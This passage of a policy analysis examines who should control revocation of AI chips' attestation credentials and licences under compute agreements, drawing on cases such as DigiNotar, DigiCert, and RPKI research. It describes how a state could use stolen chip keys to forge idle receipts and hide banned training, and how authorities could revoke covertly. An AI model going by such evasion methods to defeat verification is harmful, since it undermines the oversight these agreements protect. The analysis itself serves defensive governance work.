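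Some certificate authorities also revoked certificates already in use, including those of Russian banks, according to EFF. Böck's *Russia creates certificate authority in response to sanctions* names DigiCert and Sectigo among the companies that revoked Russian certificates or refused to issue new ones.

A chip without a valid credential keeps running, much as a website does without a valid certificate. Browsers warn visitors that such a website isn't secure, and some visitors presumably leave. Refusing to replace a website's certificates has the same effect more slowly, as the old ones expire.

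By 11 March Russia had set up its own certificate authority. It offered replacement certificates within five working days to any legal entity operating in Russia, according to The Hacker News' *Russian Pushing New State-run TLS Certificate Authority to Deal With Sanctions* (2022). At first only two browsers, Yandex and Atom, accepted them, as Digital Watch's *Russia creates its own TLS certificate authority to bypass sanctions* reports.

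The new authority also gave the Russian state a way to spy on its citizens. Whoever controls a root key that a browser trusts can certify a fake copy of any website and read what visitors type into it. GreatFire's *Well-intentioned decisions have just made it easier for Putin* argues that the foreign companies strengthened Putin's control over the Russian internet.

A national root would help much less with AI chips. It helps Russian websites because many of their visitors are Russian and can switch to a browser that trusts it. Under a compute agreement, the rival's inspectors would be checking the credentials, and they have no reason to trust a root that the state under inspection has just created. The root could still be used domestically, such as to show a Chinese cloud company's customers that its chips are genuine. It would not help chips with Petrie's off-switch, because nobody can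 change the switch's public key.

The Russian companies affected in 2022 also had more choice than a chip owner would have, because they could ask another certificate authority. Nvidia's verification service accepts only Nvidia's own certificates.

### Microsoft and Nayara Energy

On 18 July 2025 the European Union sanctioned Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner in which the Russian company Rosneft holds 49.13%. By 28 July Microsoft had suspended services that Nayara needed every day. Nayara said it had lost access to its own data and to products it had fully paid for, according to The Week's *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court* (2025). Bizz Buzz's *Microsoft restores services to Nayara Energy amid EU sanctions* reports that Nayara argued the sanctions did not apply under Indian or American law.

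Nayara turned to the Indian provider Rediff because its staff could no longer rely on Outlook and Teams, according to Outlook Business' *Microsoft Suspends Services to Russia-Backed Nayara, Firm Turns to India's Rediff*. Nayara also petitioned the Delhi High Court. According to Nayara's account in WorldECR (2025), the court issued a notice on a Monday and Microsoft restored the services two days later, before the hearing. The court left Nayara free to return if the problem recurred.

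The refinery cut its output around the same time, but the lost software doesn't seem to have been the cause. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) attributes the cuts to a shortage of fuel storage and to shipowners who wanted to end their contracts.

Microsoft is American, but it acted on European sanctions against the Indian company Nayara. A state that joins a compute agreement would therefore have to worry about pressure on the vendor from any large market where the vendor sells, as well as from the vendor's home state. Nayara recovered quickly, but a state whose chips were disabled might have less leverage. Microsoft has many customers in India and good reason to avoid a fight in an Indian court, whereas Nvidia expects no revenue from China, so a Chinese court would have less to threaten it with. Nayara also had a contract to enforce.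 A government that had cut off a rival in a crisis would be very unlikely to reverse its decision because of a notice from the rival's court.

### The Dutch police order to RIPE NCC

On 8 November 2011 the Dutch police ordered RIPE NCC to freeze the registration of four blocks of internet addresses until 22 March 2012. The order covered only the registration, so it did not itself disconnect anyone. According to a translation posted on the RIPE mailing list, the Dutch prosecutor was carrying out a US court order in a case run by federal prosecutors in New York over DNSChanger, malicious software that sent users of infected computers to the wrong websites.

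RIPE NCC obeyed the order and said in its announcement that it had told the registered contacts of their right to challenge it in court. It later announced plans to take the prosecutor to court itself. The order rested on a very general passage in Dutch police law. The Dutch Supreme Court had upheld such orders only when they intruded only slightly on people's rights, according to the Internet Governance Project.

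RIPE NCC lifted the lock on 10 January, ten weeks early, because it concluded that the order lacked a sufficient legal basis (RIPE NCC, 2012). It still wanted a ruling for future cases. Senki's *RIPE NCC Responds to the Rove Digital/DNS Changer Re-allocations* reproduces a statement giving the court date as 29 November 2012.

RIPE NCC obeyed first and then took nine weeks to settle its legal position. If a licensing body did the same with seven-day licences, all the chips would be idle for at least eight of those weeks. The case also shows that an organisation in a third country isn't necessarily beyond a great power's reach, since an American court order took effect in Amsterdam through the Dutch police. But the measure was mild and was part of a criminal investigation by two friendly governments, so it is little evidence of whether the Netherlands would help one state weaken another.

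### The order against Anthropic's models

The US government went much further on 12 June 2026, when it ordered the AI company Anthropic to suspend access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, wherever they were, including its own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to disable both models for all customers, Americans included, to be sure of complying. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that an official confirmed the order came from the Commerce Department. Earlier export controls had focused on chips and tools rather than access to AI, according to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*.

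The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had heard of a "jailbreak", a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The company said it had received only verbal evidence, and that the technique found minor software flaws that other public models could find too.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after talks with Anthropic. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that the company had pledged to address the models' security risks and agreed to work with the government on standards for future ones. Mythos 5 returned only for selected US organisations, according to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026). Ghaffary and Eastland add that OpenAI, a rival, released its own new model only to partners the administration had approved, at the government's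 request.

This case comes closest of these to the abuse that a state in a compute agreement might fear. The US government cut off foreign users within hours, on grounds the users couldn't check, and lifted the order after getting commitments. Nothing shows that the security concern was a pretext, and Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. But the victim of a false claim of compromise would be in much the same position as those users.

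The comparison has limits. Anthropic controls access to its models, so it could withdraw them immediately, whereas a chip in a foreign data centre keeps running unless it needs a licence. The order also applied to all foreigners, including allies, rather than to one rival. And it cut off Americans too, apparently because Anthropic had no quick way to separate them from everyone else. That would be easier with chips because each has its own certificate, so whoever held the power to revoke and knew which chips were in which country could spare its own citizens and allies.

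### How narrowly could an authority aim?

Researchers have worked out how an authority could target a single victim in the internet's routing system. Networks announce to each other which blocks of addresses they can reach, and a dishonest network can claim someone else's block and receive its traffic. The Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI) is a certificate system that helps prevent this. A regional registry certifies the addresses it has given to a large internet provider, which certifies smaller blocks for its customers, and so on. Each holder can also sign an authorisation naming the network allowed to announce a block.

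The designers of RPKI assumed that these authorities would be honest. In *On the Risk of Misbehaving RPKI Authorities*, Cooper, Heilman and colleagues (2013) examined what a dishonest one could do. They found that an authority can take back addresses by revoking a certificate it has issued, and compared it to a landlord who can evict a tenant over a political disagreement. Revocation normally leaves an entry on a public list. But each authority also runs the directory from which others download its certificates, so it can delete a certificate, or replace it with one that covers fewer addresses, without leaving an entry. Observers would find this hard to distinguish from routine maintenance.

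In the study's main example, the American provider Sprint wants to cancel one authorisation that depends on a certificate it issued to Continental Broadband. The authorisation covers 4,096 addresses. Revoking Continental's certificate would also destroy four other authorisations, and the outcry might deter Sprint. It can avoid that damage in three steps:

1. Sprint finds 256 addresses inside the target's block that none of the other four authorisations use.
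2. It replaces Continental's certificate with one that covers only the remaining 3,840 addresses.
3. The target's authorisation now includes addresses that the certificate above it does not cover, so it becomes invalid. The other four remain good.

If there is no such gap, Sprint can first re-sign the other authorisations in its own name and then shrink the certificate. Observers could spot this more easily, because those authorisations would appear under a different signer. Targets further down the chain require more re-signing.

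A network whose RPKI authorisation is revoked doesn't necessarily go offline. If no other authorisation covers its addresses, its route becomes "unknown", the same status as a network that has never used RPKI. If another authorisation covers a larger block that includes those addresses, the route becomes "invalid", as a hijacker's would, and networks that drop invalid routes stop sending it traffic. How much harm the authority can do therefore depends on the relying parties, as it does with chip reports.

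An authority can also cancel authorisations in other countries. The North American registry could do so in Europe and the Middle East through Sprint, and a certificate for the American company Level 3 would cover networks in Russia and China. The researchers worked partly from a model of RPKI's future, because it then held only about 1,200 to 1,400 authorisations, less than 1% of the number they expected. They showed that the design allowed such cancellations but did not report that any had happened.

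The issuer can target a single AI chip directly because each chip has its own certificate. The lesson about secrecy is more useful. An online status service answers each relying party separately, so a dishonest holder could answer "revoked" to the inspectors and "good" to the chip's owner. But both answers carry the holder's signature, so the owner could expose the deception by comparing answers with the inspectors. *From the Consent of the Routed* (Heilman, Cooper and colleagues, 2014) describes tools that some of the same researchers later built to expose suspicious changes in RPKI.

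### Would the fear of losing trust prevent abuse?

The main argument against worrying about abuse is that abuse would drive away the vendor's other customers, so its home state would lose sales and influence. Marby made a similar argument about trust in ICANN. Victims and bystanders do react. Nayara found an Indian supplier, and Russia built its own root. AM.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026) reports that after the order against Anthropic, the British AI minister raised the question of technological sovereignty and pointed to the government's £1.1 billion investment in AI chips.

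The argument can be put as a comparison. Let G be what the holder gains from abuse, V the value of the trade and influence it would lose if others stopped trusting it, and p the chance that they decide it has abused its power and act on that. Abuse pays if

- G > p × V

In peacetime, the gain from disabling a rival's chips (G) is usually small and the value of future sales (V) is enormous, so a holder of revocation power with many customers has good reason to behave. Just before a war, G could be enormous too, and future sales would hardly matter. The holder can also lower the chance of losing those sales (p) by falsely claiming that the chips were stolen or by delaying a licence. Targeting only the rival lowers p too, because customers who suffer no harm have less reason to complain.

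V can also be small, as with Nvidia's remaining sales in China. Angry customers elsewhere might stay anyway, because few companies can supply comparable chips. The deterrent is even weaker if a government orders the revocation, since the government gets the benefit while the vendor takes much of the loss.

Licences make these problems worse because they raise G, the holder's gain from revocation. Revoking credentials alone gains the holder so little that even a modest loss of trust could outweigh it. Licences also let the holder stop the chips, which gives it much more to gain, most of all in a crisis, when concern for its reputation is least likely to restrain it.

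## What does slow or blocked revocation cost after a real compromise?

Slow revocation lets whoever has a stolen key keep deceiving relying parties, and the damage grows with the number of keys and days. In 2011, a forged certificate for Google went unrevoked for seven weeks. By then, someone had probably used it to spy on hundreds of thousands of people. A compute agreement could have the same problem if it gave many states a say over revocation to prevent abuse, because any of them might then be able to delay it.

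### What a thief can do with an attestation key

A thief with chip 4417's secret key can answer the inspectors from any computer and claim that the chip is running approved software while it does something else. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) points out that the thief could also fake the chip's location, so the chip could even be in another country.

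The host state is the most likely to steal a chip's keys, because it has the chips in its own buildings and can work on them for as long as it likes. In 2025 researchers showed that they could extract such keys from current processors.

Suppose a state has declared 100,000 chips under compute accounting and has extracted the keys of 2,000 of them. It can sign receipts showing that those 2,000 chips were idle while it uses them for a banned training run. The amount it can hide is simple to work out:

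- hidden computing = number of stolen keys × days until revocation takes effect

Ten days would give the state 20,000 chip-days, which its whole fleet could supply in about five hours, so a small theft that is discovered quickly may matter little. A year would give it 730,000 chip-days.

Stealing an intermediate key is worse, because the state could then certify keys it made itself and forge reports for a whole product line without opening any chips. Inspectors could catch this if they had recorded every chip's public key at installation, since the forged certificates would contain different keys.

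An outsider with a stolen key could also forge receipts that make an honest state appear to be cheating, or pass off his own computer as a trusted chip and get the decryption key for someone else's AI model.

### Detection, decision and distribution

The period of exposure has three parts:

- exposure = time to detect the theft + time to decide on revocation + time for the decision to take effect

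The last part of the delay is at most 24 hours if chips' status is checked against a list daily. With seven-day licences, it is up to seven days, or 3.5 days on average if renewals are evenly spread. The table adds the time the authority takes to decide.

| Time to decide | Status list checked daily: longest exposure | Seven-day licence: average exposure | Seven-day licence: longest exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
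| One hour | 1 day 1 hour | 3 days 13 hours | 7 days 1 hour |
| One week | 8 days | 10.5 days | 14 days |
| One blocked month (30 days) | 31 days | 33.5 days | 37 days |

The choice of revocation mechanism makes a big difference if the authority decides within an hour, but it hardly matters if one member blocks the decision for a month, and a faster status list would then be a waste of money. In the 2,000-key example, a month-long block with daily status checks would give the cheating state up to 62,000 chip-days.

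Even if a licence is refused, anyone with a copy of the chip's key can still sign reports in its name until relying parties learn to reject those reports.

The table leaves out the time needed to detect a theft because nobody can put a limit on it. Reports signed with a stolen key are valid, so nothing in them reveals the theft. Inspectors might notice one chip answering from two places at once, or a defector might tell them. Even after a revocation, they would have to recheck every report they had accepted since the theft, if they could find out when it happened.

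### Revocation deadlines on the web

The certificate system of the web offers the best record of how people revoke under pressure. Its rules come from the CA/Browser Forum, in which certificate authorities and browser makers vote on common standards. CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements* sets these deadlines, with an exception for short-lived website certificates:

- 24 hours, if the authority obtains evidence that someone has compromised a website's secret key;
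- five days, and preferably 24 hours, if it learns of a proven method that exposes such a key to compromise;
- seven days for an intermediate certificate, if someone has compromised its key.

The authority must investigate the problem, decide whether to revoke, and publish any revocation before a deadline that is measured from the first report of the problem. It may consider how much a revocation would hurt its customers, but only to choose a date before the deadline. Relying parties have no such deadline, and the rules only advise them to check for revocations.

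An intermediate key is allowed the most time even though it can do the most damage, probably because revoking an intermediate certificate also invalidates all the good certificates below it. The rules for website certificates used to be stricter. According to the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC6 version 3* (2018), authorities had to revoke within 24 hours for any of 15 problems. The ballot gave them longer where there was no immediate threat.

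The five-day rule would be drastic for AI chips. If a laboratory shows how to extract the key from one chip, the same method probably works on every chip of that model. Under a rule like the web's, the vendor would have five days to revoke the credentials of all those chips, including chips whose keys no one had stolen. A website's owner can generate a new key in minutes, but a chip's key may be fixed at the factory, and a new key would be no safer if the same method could extract it.

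### DigiNotar, 2011

DigiNotar was a Dutch company that issued certificates for websites and for the Dutch government. Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues (2012), in *Black Tulip*, investigated a break-in there for the security company Fox-IT. The dates below come from their report and from the interim one, Prins (2011), in *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach*:

- **17 June 2011:** An intruder gets into DigiNotar's web servers.
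- **10 July:** The intruder issues a forged certificate for Google.
- **19 July:** A routine automated test, which had not been working, is repaired and finds other forged certificates. DigiNotar revokes the ones it knows about.
- **4 August:** Use of the forged Google certificate starts to rise quickly.
- **28 August:** A Gmail user in Iran posts a warning that his browser has shown him.
- **29 August:** DigiNotar revokes the Google certificate.

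Detection took almost all of the seven weeks. Once outsiders pointed to the certificate, DigiNotar revoked it within about a day. By then 298,140 internet addresses had come into contact with it, 95% of them in Iran. Hoogstraaten and colleagues treat the address count as a very rough guide to the number of victims, because several people can share one address and one person can use several.

DigiNotar had revoked more than 300 forged certificates by the end of July, but this one was missing from its records. Its status server made the problem worse because, in line with the standard of the time, it returned "good" for any certificate that had not been revoked, even one DigiNotar had no record of issuing. On 1 September DigiNotar changed the server to return "revoked" for any certificate that was not on a list of known good ones. A compute agreement would need the same precaution against a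 stolen intermediate key, because the thief could create credentials for chips that don't exist, and nobody can revoke a credential without knowing about it.

DigiNotar also knew about the break-in for 40 days before the public did. *Operation Black Tulip*, a paper from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, concludes that immediate reporting and a swift response would have limited the damage considerably. If browser makers had stopped trusting DigiNotar's root keys in July, the forged Google certificate would have been useless by August, when heavy use of it began. But DigiNotar had an obvious reason to keep quiet, because disclosure could ruin its business. A court declared it bankrupt just over three weeks after the news came out. Any company that issues chip credentials would be similarly tempted to hide a break-in.

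The Dutch government then sought a delay at home. On 3 September it publicly withdrew its trust in DigiNotar. Two days later Microsoft announced an update that would make Windows reject all DigiNotar certificates. Microsoft would hold the update back in the Netherlands for a week at the Dutch government's explicit request, according to Forstrom (2011), in *More on Microsoft's response to the DigiNotar compromise*. The government wanted time to replace its own certificates and, according to Computerwoche's *Microsoft patches SSL security threat*, to give businesses time too. DutchNews' *Diginotar hack almost closed down government websites* (2011) reports that most Dutch government sites had nearly gone offline.

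The certificates issued under the government's own programme stayed in force until 28 September. The tax administration kept some of its certificates longer, with extra security measures, because it judged the remaining risk minimal.

The Dutch government took a risk by asking for a week's delay, but not an absurd one. Prins had found no proof that the intruder had forged any government certificates, though he couldn't explain two serial numbers on the server that issued government certificates. Dutch users could also install Microsoft's update by hand. The known spying was almost entirely in Iran, so the delay probably did little harm, though the government could not have been sure of that when it asked.

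### DigiCert, 2024

In July 2024 DigiCert had to revoke 83,267 website certificates, although nobody had stolen a key. One of its checks on whether a customer controlled a web address had omitted an underscore. According to DigiCert (2024), the fault dated from August 2019, affected about 0.4% of the relevant checks, and carried a practically negligible risk. An outsider's question had prompted an earlier investigation, which missed the fault. The rules still required DigiCert to revoke the certificates within 24 hours, and it told customers that it could allow no extensions.

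It did allow them. The company's own incident report, Rowley (2024), in *DigiCert*, gives the times in UTC:

- **29 July, 02:17:** DigiCert files a first report of the fault.
- **29 July, 22:36:** It has a list of the affected certificates and warns customers that it will revoke them within 24 hours.
- **30 July, 11:33:** It learns that a customer has asked a court to stop it.
- **30 July, 19:01:** The court grants a temporary restraining order.
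- **30 July, 19:52:** DigiCert decides to take up to five days over the revocations.
- **3 August, 20:47:** It reports that it has revoked all of the website certificates.

The customer was Alegeus, which runs healthcare accounts for employees of American companies. *Dealing with Temporary Restraining Orders* (2025), a set of CA/Browser Forum slides on the case, reports that Alegeus argued that revocation would harm millions of people, that DigiCert had caused the problem, and that a seven-day delay would hurt nobody. The slides also note that the court didn't see all of the contract documents. The Forum's rules require customers to accept that an authority may revoke immediately when the rules demand it.

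The order protected only Alegeus's certificates. The other customers got their extra days because many of them also said they could not replace their certificates in time. DigiCert (2024) told customers that some operators of critical infrastructure could not replace their certificates without interrupting services, and invited requests for delay in exceptional circumstances. CISA's *DigiCert Certificate Revocations* (2024), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency, warned that the revocations might disrupt websites and other services. Even with the extension, a large German telecoms company added Saturday shifts to replace several thousand certificates, according to heise online's *DigiCert*.

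DigiCert could not tell which requests for extra time were exceptional. Rowley reports that reviewing them overwhelmed the staff, so on 1 August, within two days of making the exception, the company gave the extra time to everyone who had not already finished. Some customers had mistaken the warning email for a scam, and most had no automatic way to replace a certificate.

Even the start of the 24-hour deadline was open to dispute. DigiCert counted from when it had the list of certificates, 20 hours after it had reported the fault. An agreement that set a deadline for revocation would have to specify which event starts the deadline period, because the side that wanted more time would choose the later event.

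Browser makers can punish authorities for delay by no longer trusting them. About a month earlier, Google had announced that Chrome would stop trusting another authority, Entrust. Many of Entrust's failures were late revocations, as *Health Industry Company Sues to Prevent Certificate Revocation* (2024) points out. But Google told DigiCert that this delay alone would not be grounds for action, and accepted that DigiCert's customers were facing real difficulties.

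The delay did no known harm, as one would expect with such a minor fault. The case is better evidence of what happens when thousands of customers aren't ready for a strict deadline. It also shows that sole control of the revocation key would not guarantee that a vendor could act quickly. If Nvidia had assets or staff in the host state, a court there could order it to leave a credential in force, as the court in Utah ordered DigiCert.

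### Who would block a revocation?

The state using the stolen keys has the most to gain from blocking their revocation. If it extracted the keys from its own chips, each day of delay gives it another day of hidden computing. It also knows that the accusation is true, so it can't expect an investigation to clear it. If the agreement gives each member a veto, the accused state can veto the revocation.

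A state might also want to block revocation for chips it doesn't own. If its spies had copied keys from a rival's chips and were using them to obtain the rival's AI models, it would want those keys to remain valid. It would be unlikely to admit this, but it could delay revocation by asking for more evidence.

The accusing state may also be slow to act. If it learned of the theft from an informant, sharing its evidence might get the informant killed. Without that evidence, the other members would have to choose between revoking on one state's word and waiting. Their doubts would be reasonable, since a false claim of theft is one of the best ways to disguise a politically motivated revocation.

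An honest state can also have good reason to resist revocation. Suppose thieves have copied an intermediate key that 50,000 of the state's chips depend on. The chips are all genuine, but if the intermediate certificate were revoked, the state could no longer prove what they are doing and might lose their licences too. The Dutch government faced a milder version of this choice in 2011 and asked for a delay, although it had no part in the forgery.

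A refusal to revoke does not prove that a state is cheating. Honest states would also object, citing hospitals and lost research, and a cheating state can copy their arguments.

Replacing certificates quickly would make that excuse less convincing. If thieves have stolen only the intermediate key, the vendor can in principle certify the same chips again under a new key, using its factory records to tell real chips from invented ones. An honest state would then lose much less from revocation. Recertification fails if the thieves have altered the records, as the intruder did at DigiNotar, or if they can extract keys from the chips themselves.

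A veto can stop the official revocation, but it can't make the other side's inspectors believe a report. Microsoft did not need DigiNotar's permission to stop trusting its root keys. In an agreement between two rival states, the one that suspects a theft could likewise reject the affected reports and say so. The other could then reply that its credentials were officially valid and that its accuser was breaking the agreement. A long block may therefore damage the agreement more through this dispute than through the computing it hides.

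Licences are different because a licensed chip keeps running even if other members no longer trust it. If the agreement requires a vote to refuse a renewal, blocking that vote keeps the chips running.

### Is a late revocation worse than a mistaken one?

It depends on how likely the theft is and how many good chips would suffer. Let q be the probability that the theft is real, H the harm that each day of delay would do if it is, and M the daily harm from discrediting good chips. If every suspect chip has its own certificate, a revocation does unnecessary harm only when the suspicion is false. Revoking at once is better than waiting if

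- q × H > (1 − q) × M

If the chips share an intermediate certificate, nearly all of them may be good even when the theft is real. The condition is then roughly

- q × H > M

Suppose the members are 90% sure of a compromise. With separate certificates, they should revoke if a day's delay would do more than about a ninth of the harm of discrediting the chips for a day. With a shared certificate, the delay would have to do more than about 1.1 times that harm, a threshold ten times as high. Putting fewer chips under each intermediate certificate would reduce the harm of discrediting them and make a quick decision easier.

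Nobody can measure H or M precisely, but the harm from delay can be permanent. If revocation is blocked for a month and a state uses that time to train a banned model, it can keep and copy the model after the revocation. A mistaken revocation of credentials is easier to correct, because the chips keep running, inspectors can visit, and the vendor can recertify the chips. A temporary suspension would reduce the harm from a mistake further. When only credentials are at stake, the members should therefore usually prefer to act early.

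Wrongly refusing operating licences would do far more harm than wrongly revoking credentials. Fifty thousand good chips would stop within a week, along with whatever hospitals, banks and laboratories were running on them, and the lost work would be unrecoverable. The victim might also take the mistake for an attack. Refusing a licence should therefore require much stronger evidence than revoking a credential, even if both decisions follow from the same suspected theft.

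### When can other evidence make up for a delay?

A delay is easier to tolerate if inspectors can learn what they need without the chips' reports. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often take the place of technology that isn't ready. Inspectors could count the chips in a data centre and install cameras to check that none leave. If the agreement only limits how many chips a state has and where it keeps them, these checks could replace the chips' reports quite well during a month when revocation is blocked.

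Cameras would not be enough for an agreement about what the chips compute, because a rack looks the same whether its chips are forecasting the weather or training a banned model. Measuring power use would help a little. If a state forged receipts to show that 2,000 busy chips were idle, the electricity meter would presumably reveal it. But Scher and Thiergart think it would be difficult to tell one kind of work from another by power use if a state were trying to hide the difference, though temporary access to the code might help.

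Inspectors could also repeat a sample of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trust. A state that had forged its receipts would then need real results to match them, and producing those would use up some of the computing it was trying to hide. The data centre would have to exist before the theft, and building one that both rivals trust would be hard.

Limiting the connections between chips may be more useful. In an example from Scher and Thiergart, 128 chips can exchange data quickly with each other but only slowly with the outside. They can still run a model that produces text, but they can't efficiently join a large training run spread over many such groups of chips. Inspectors would check the equipment and its cables, so a stolen attestation key would not help the state get around the limit.

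Satellites and spies don't need permission from the suspected state, but they show less. Harack, Trager and colleagues write in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states can observe the broad shape of each other's investments in computing and power, but can't reliably learn the details of what other states are computing. They regard every verification tool as imperfect and recommend combining several.

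A week's delay in revoking a few hundred keys would therefore be tolerable if inspectors were already on site, had an independent count of the chips, and could check a physical limit on the chips' connections. It would be much more dangerous if the thieves had an intermediate key and the inspectors had never been inside the building. Small sites add to the danger. Scher and Thiergart warn that a state could spread a secret training run over many data centres of perhaps 5,000 chips each, and inspectors could not reach them all in the first week.

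## Should each state control the credentials of the chips on its territory?

If each state controlled the credentials of the chips on its territory, no foreign company or government could revoke them. But the government most likely to have tampered with a chip would then decide whether to revoke its credential. Other states could still refuse to believe the chip's reports, but the chip would keep running.

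Here, "national control" means control by the host state, where the chips are located, regardless of where they came from. The term can also mean control by the vendor's home state, such as American power over Nvidia's keys.

### How a host state would take over the credentials

Suppose Brazil imports 10,000 Nvidia chips under a compute agreement. Each arrives with a certificate from Nvidia, and Brazil enrols it under a root key of its own:

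1. A Brazilian agency uses attestation, backed by Nvidia's certificate, to confirm that the chip is genuine.
2. It signs a new certificate for the chip's existing public key, under Brazil's root.
3. It publishes a signed list of the certificates it has revoked.
4. Every other state decides whether to add Brazil's root to the roots it trusts.

The chip keeps the same secret key, so nobody has to open or alter it. From then on, inspectors check Brazil's certificate and revocation list. They could ignore Nvidia if it later revoked its own certificates for these chips. They would need their own checking software to replace Nvidia's service, but would still need Nvidia's list of fingerprints for genuine firmware.

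Brazil could cheat at the second step by certifying a key it had made on an ordinary computer. To prevent this, foreign inspectors could check Nvidia's certificates themselves during enrolment and keep a record of the public keys. They would rely on Nvidia only at that point, so Nvidia would have no lasting power over the credentials.

### Electronic passports

States already run a system like this for electronic passports, which carry a chip with the holder's details and the issuing state's signature. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for air travel, sets the technical rules. According to its *ePassport Basics*, more than 140 states and other bodies issue these passports.

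Under ICAO's *Doc 9303, Machine Readable Travel Documents, Part 12* (2015), each state has one national root, with no authority above it. The root certifies the keys that sign passports, and ICAO recommends that a state use each of those keys for no more than three months. A border computer in another country checks the signature on the passport, then the signing key's certificate against a stored copy of the national root, and finally the issuing state's revocation list. (These details come from the seventh edition. ICAO's *Publications* now lists an eighth.)

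A national root can revoke only certificates that it issued, so France can't revoke a German one. Each state must publish a new revocation list at least every 90 days, even if it has revoked nothing, and within 48 hours of revoking a certificate.

ICAO runs a central directory that distributes the certificates and lists. Its own powers are small:

- It can reject an upload that fails its checks. It tests each upload against the root that the state has deposited, so one state can't publish a revocation list in another's name.
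- It can change its mind before publication. When ICAO (2020) described the system, the directory held revocation lists for 24 hours and certificates for 48.
- It can leave a root off its Master List, a signed collection of national roots that other states may use.
- It can revoke certificates that it issued itself. ICAO has its own root for signing a list used to check health documents, and publishes a revocation list for that root.

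ICAO can't revoke a state's root or any certificate below it. Even the certificate that signs ICAO's main Master List comes from the United Nations' root, according to ICAO, so under these rules only the UN could revoke it. ICAO also couldn't block a state's revocation by rejecting the state's revocation list, because states mainly exchange these lists directly. In 2021, ICAO stopped sorting faulty certificates into a separate part of the directory. ICAO's *Frequently Asked Questions* says the directory is not a regulatory body for approving conformance.

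Each state that receives foreign passports decides which issuers to trust. ICAO's *Master List Policy and Procedure* (2020) says only that ICAO has checked where the listed root certificates came from, not that they are trustworthy. It also lets each state decide whether to accept a root when the matching revocation list is unavailable to that state. Many states combine several factors into a trust rating for each foreign root, according to ICAO's *ePassport Validation Roadmap Tool Validating CSCA*. A failed electronic check doesn't make a passport invalid, because the border officer can still examine it by other means.

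The passport system shows that well over a hundred issuers can run their own roots without giving anyone the power to revoke them all. It is much weaker evidence that states would revoke honestly in a compute agreement. A state normally wants to stop forgeries of its passports, because other countries' trust in the real ones can affect whether its citizens need visas. But if it gives a spy a real passport in a false name, the signature is valid, and no revocation list will show that the name is false. A compute agreement has to deal mainly with this kind of cheating by the state itself.

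The passport timetable would also be slow for chips. If a state took its full 48 hours to upload a list, ICAO held it for 24 hours, and the receiving states met their 48-hour target for updating border posts, the list would take five days to reach those posts.

A compute agreement would also have to settle which government counts as the host of which chips. Mainland China, Hong Kong and Macao issue passports under the same country code, and border authorities tell the passports apart by the organisation named in the certificate. Taiwan, which Beijing claims and which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, would be a much harder case.

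### What would the host state gain?

If chips have credentials but need no licences, controlling the credentials protects the host state from a false accusation that carries official weight. Nvidia could no longer put Brazil in breach of the agreement by revoking certificates, whether by mistake or on American orders.

If the chips need operating licences, the host state must also hold the licence key to be safe from a foreign shutdown. Aarne and Petrie consider licences signed by the government of the place where each chip is meant to be used. Because the public key in Petrie's off-switch is permanent, the vendor would have to make separate batches for each country, and a chip that Brazil resold to India would still need Brazilian licences. Putting the key in firmware would avoid both problems but leave the firmware's signer in control.

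The host government would also gain power over everyone else who runs chips in the country. An American cloud company with a data centre in Brazil might need a new licence from Brazil every week to keep it running. Aarne and Petrie warn that a government could abuse such licences against individual users.

### Would a cheating state revoke its own chips' credentials?

A state that has secretly tampered with its chips has no reason to revoke their credentials, since the valid credentials are what make its false reports believable. Other states would have to find the tampering themselves. Suppose the host has tampered with n chips and inspectors examine a share p of all its chips, chosen at random:

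- chance of examining at least one tampered chip = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Aarne and Petrie apply this formula to testing new chips at the factory. Inspectors who examined one chip in 1,000 would have an 86% chance of picking at least one tampered chip if there were 2,000 of them, but only an 18% chance if there were 200. They would also have to recognise the tampering.

Once other states had evidence, they could act on it without the host's consent. They could reject reports from the suspect chips, from all the chips that one office had enrolled, or from every chip under the host's root. This is a good response to uncertain evidence, because a state that made a mistake could start accepting the reports again the same day.

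But rejecting the reports leaves the chips running. If 2,000 tampered chips are training a banned model, they can finish training it. And if inspectors don't know which chips the host has tampered with, they may have to reject its whole root, and then they can no longer verify what its untampered chips are doing either.

States may also disagree about whom to distrust. No passport authority has to put any particular root on its Master List, so a passport might pass the electronic check at one border and fail at another. That does little harm at an airport, where an officer can look at the passport. Under a compute agreement, a host's allies could accept its reports while its rivals rejected them, leaving the members without an agreed answer on whether it was complying.

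Distrust therefore deters cheating only if something worse follows, such as sanctions or the collapse of the agreement. Aarne and Petrie think the threat of collapse could be enough. They imagine two blocs that can either keep to an agreement or race for dominance in AI, with a risk that the race ends in catastrophe for both. A simplified version of their model shows why quick detection matters. Let w be the chance that the first side to break the agreement wins the race, and c the chance of catastrophe. If the present balance of power is worth 1 to each side, winning is worth 1.5, and both losing and catastrophe are worth 0, breaking the agreement doesn't pay as long as

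- 1.5 × w × (1 − c) ≤ 1

If w is 75%, a catastrophe risk of 11% is enough to keep both sides in the agreement, which is close to the figure of about 10% that Aarne and Petrie give. If w is 90%, the risk has to be 26%. A host that can hide its tampering for longer gets a bigger head start, which raises w. Host control would therefore make the agreement less stable unless inspectors or spies could make up for the host's failure to revoke credentials.

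### What if the host and a foreign state must both agree?

A mixed system would require agreement between the host and a foreign state, such as the vendor's home state. This could mean that both must agree to revoke a credential, or that both must agree to keep it in force. The two rules have opposite effects:

| Rule | A foreign state falsely claims that someone has stolen a key | The host hides tampered chips |
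|---|---|---|
| The host alone revokes | The credential stays in force | The credential stays in force |
| Both must agree to revoke | The host refuses, and the credential stays in force | The host refuses, and the credential stays in force |
| Both must agree to keep the credential in force | The foreign state withdraws its agreement, and the credential fails | The foreign state withdraws its agreement, and the credential fails |

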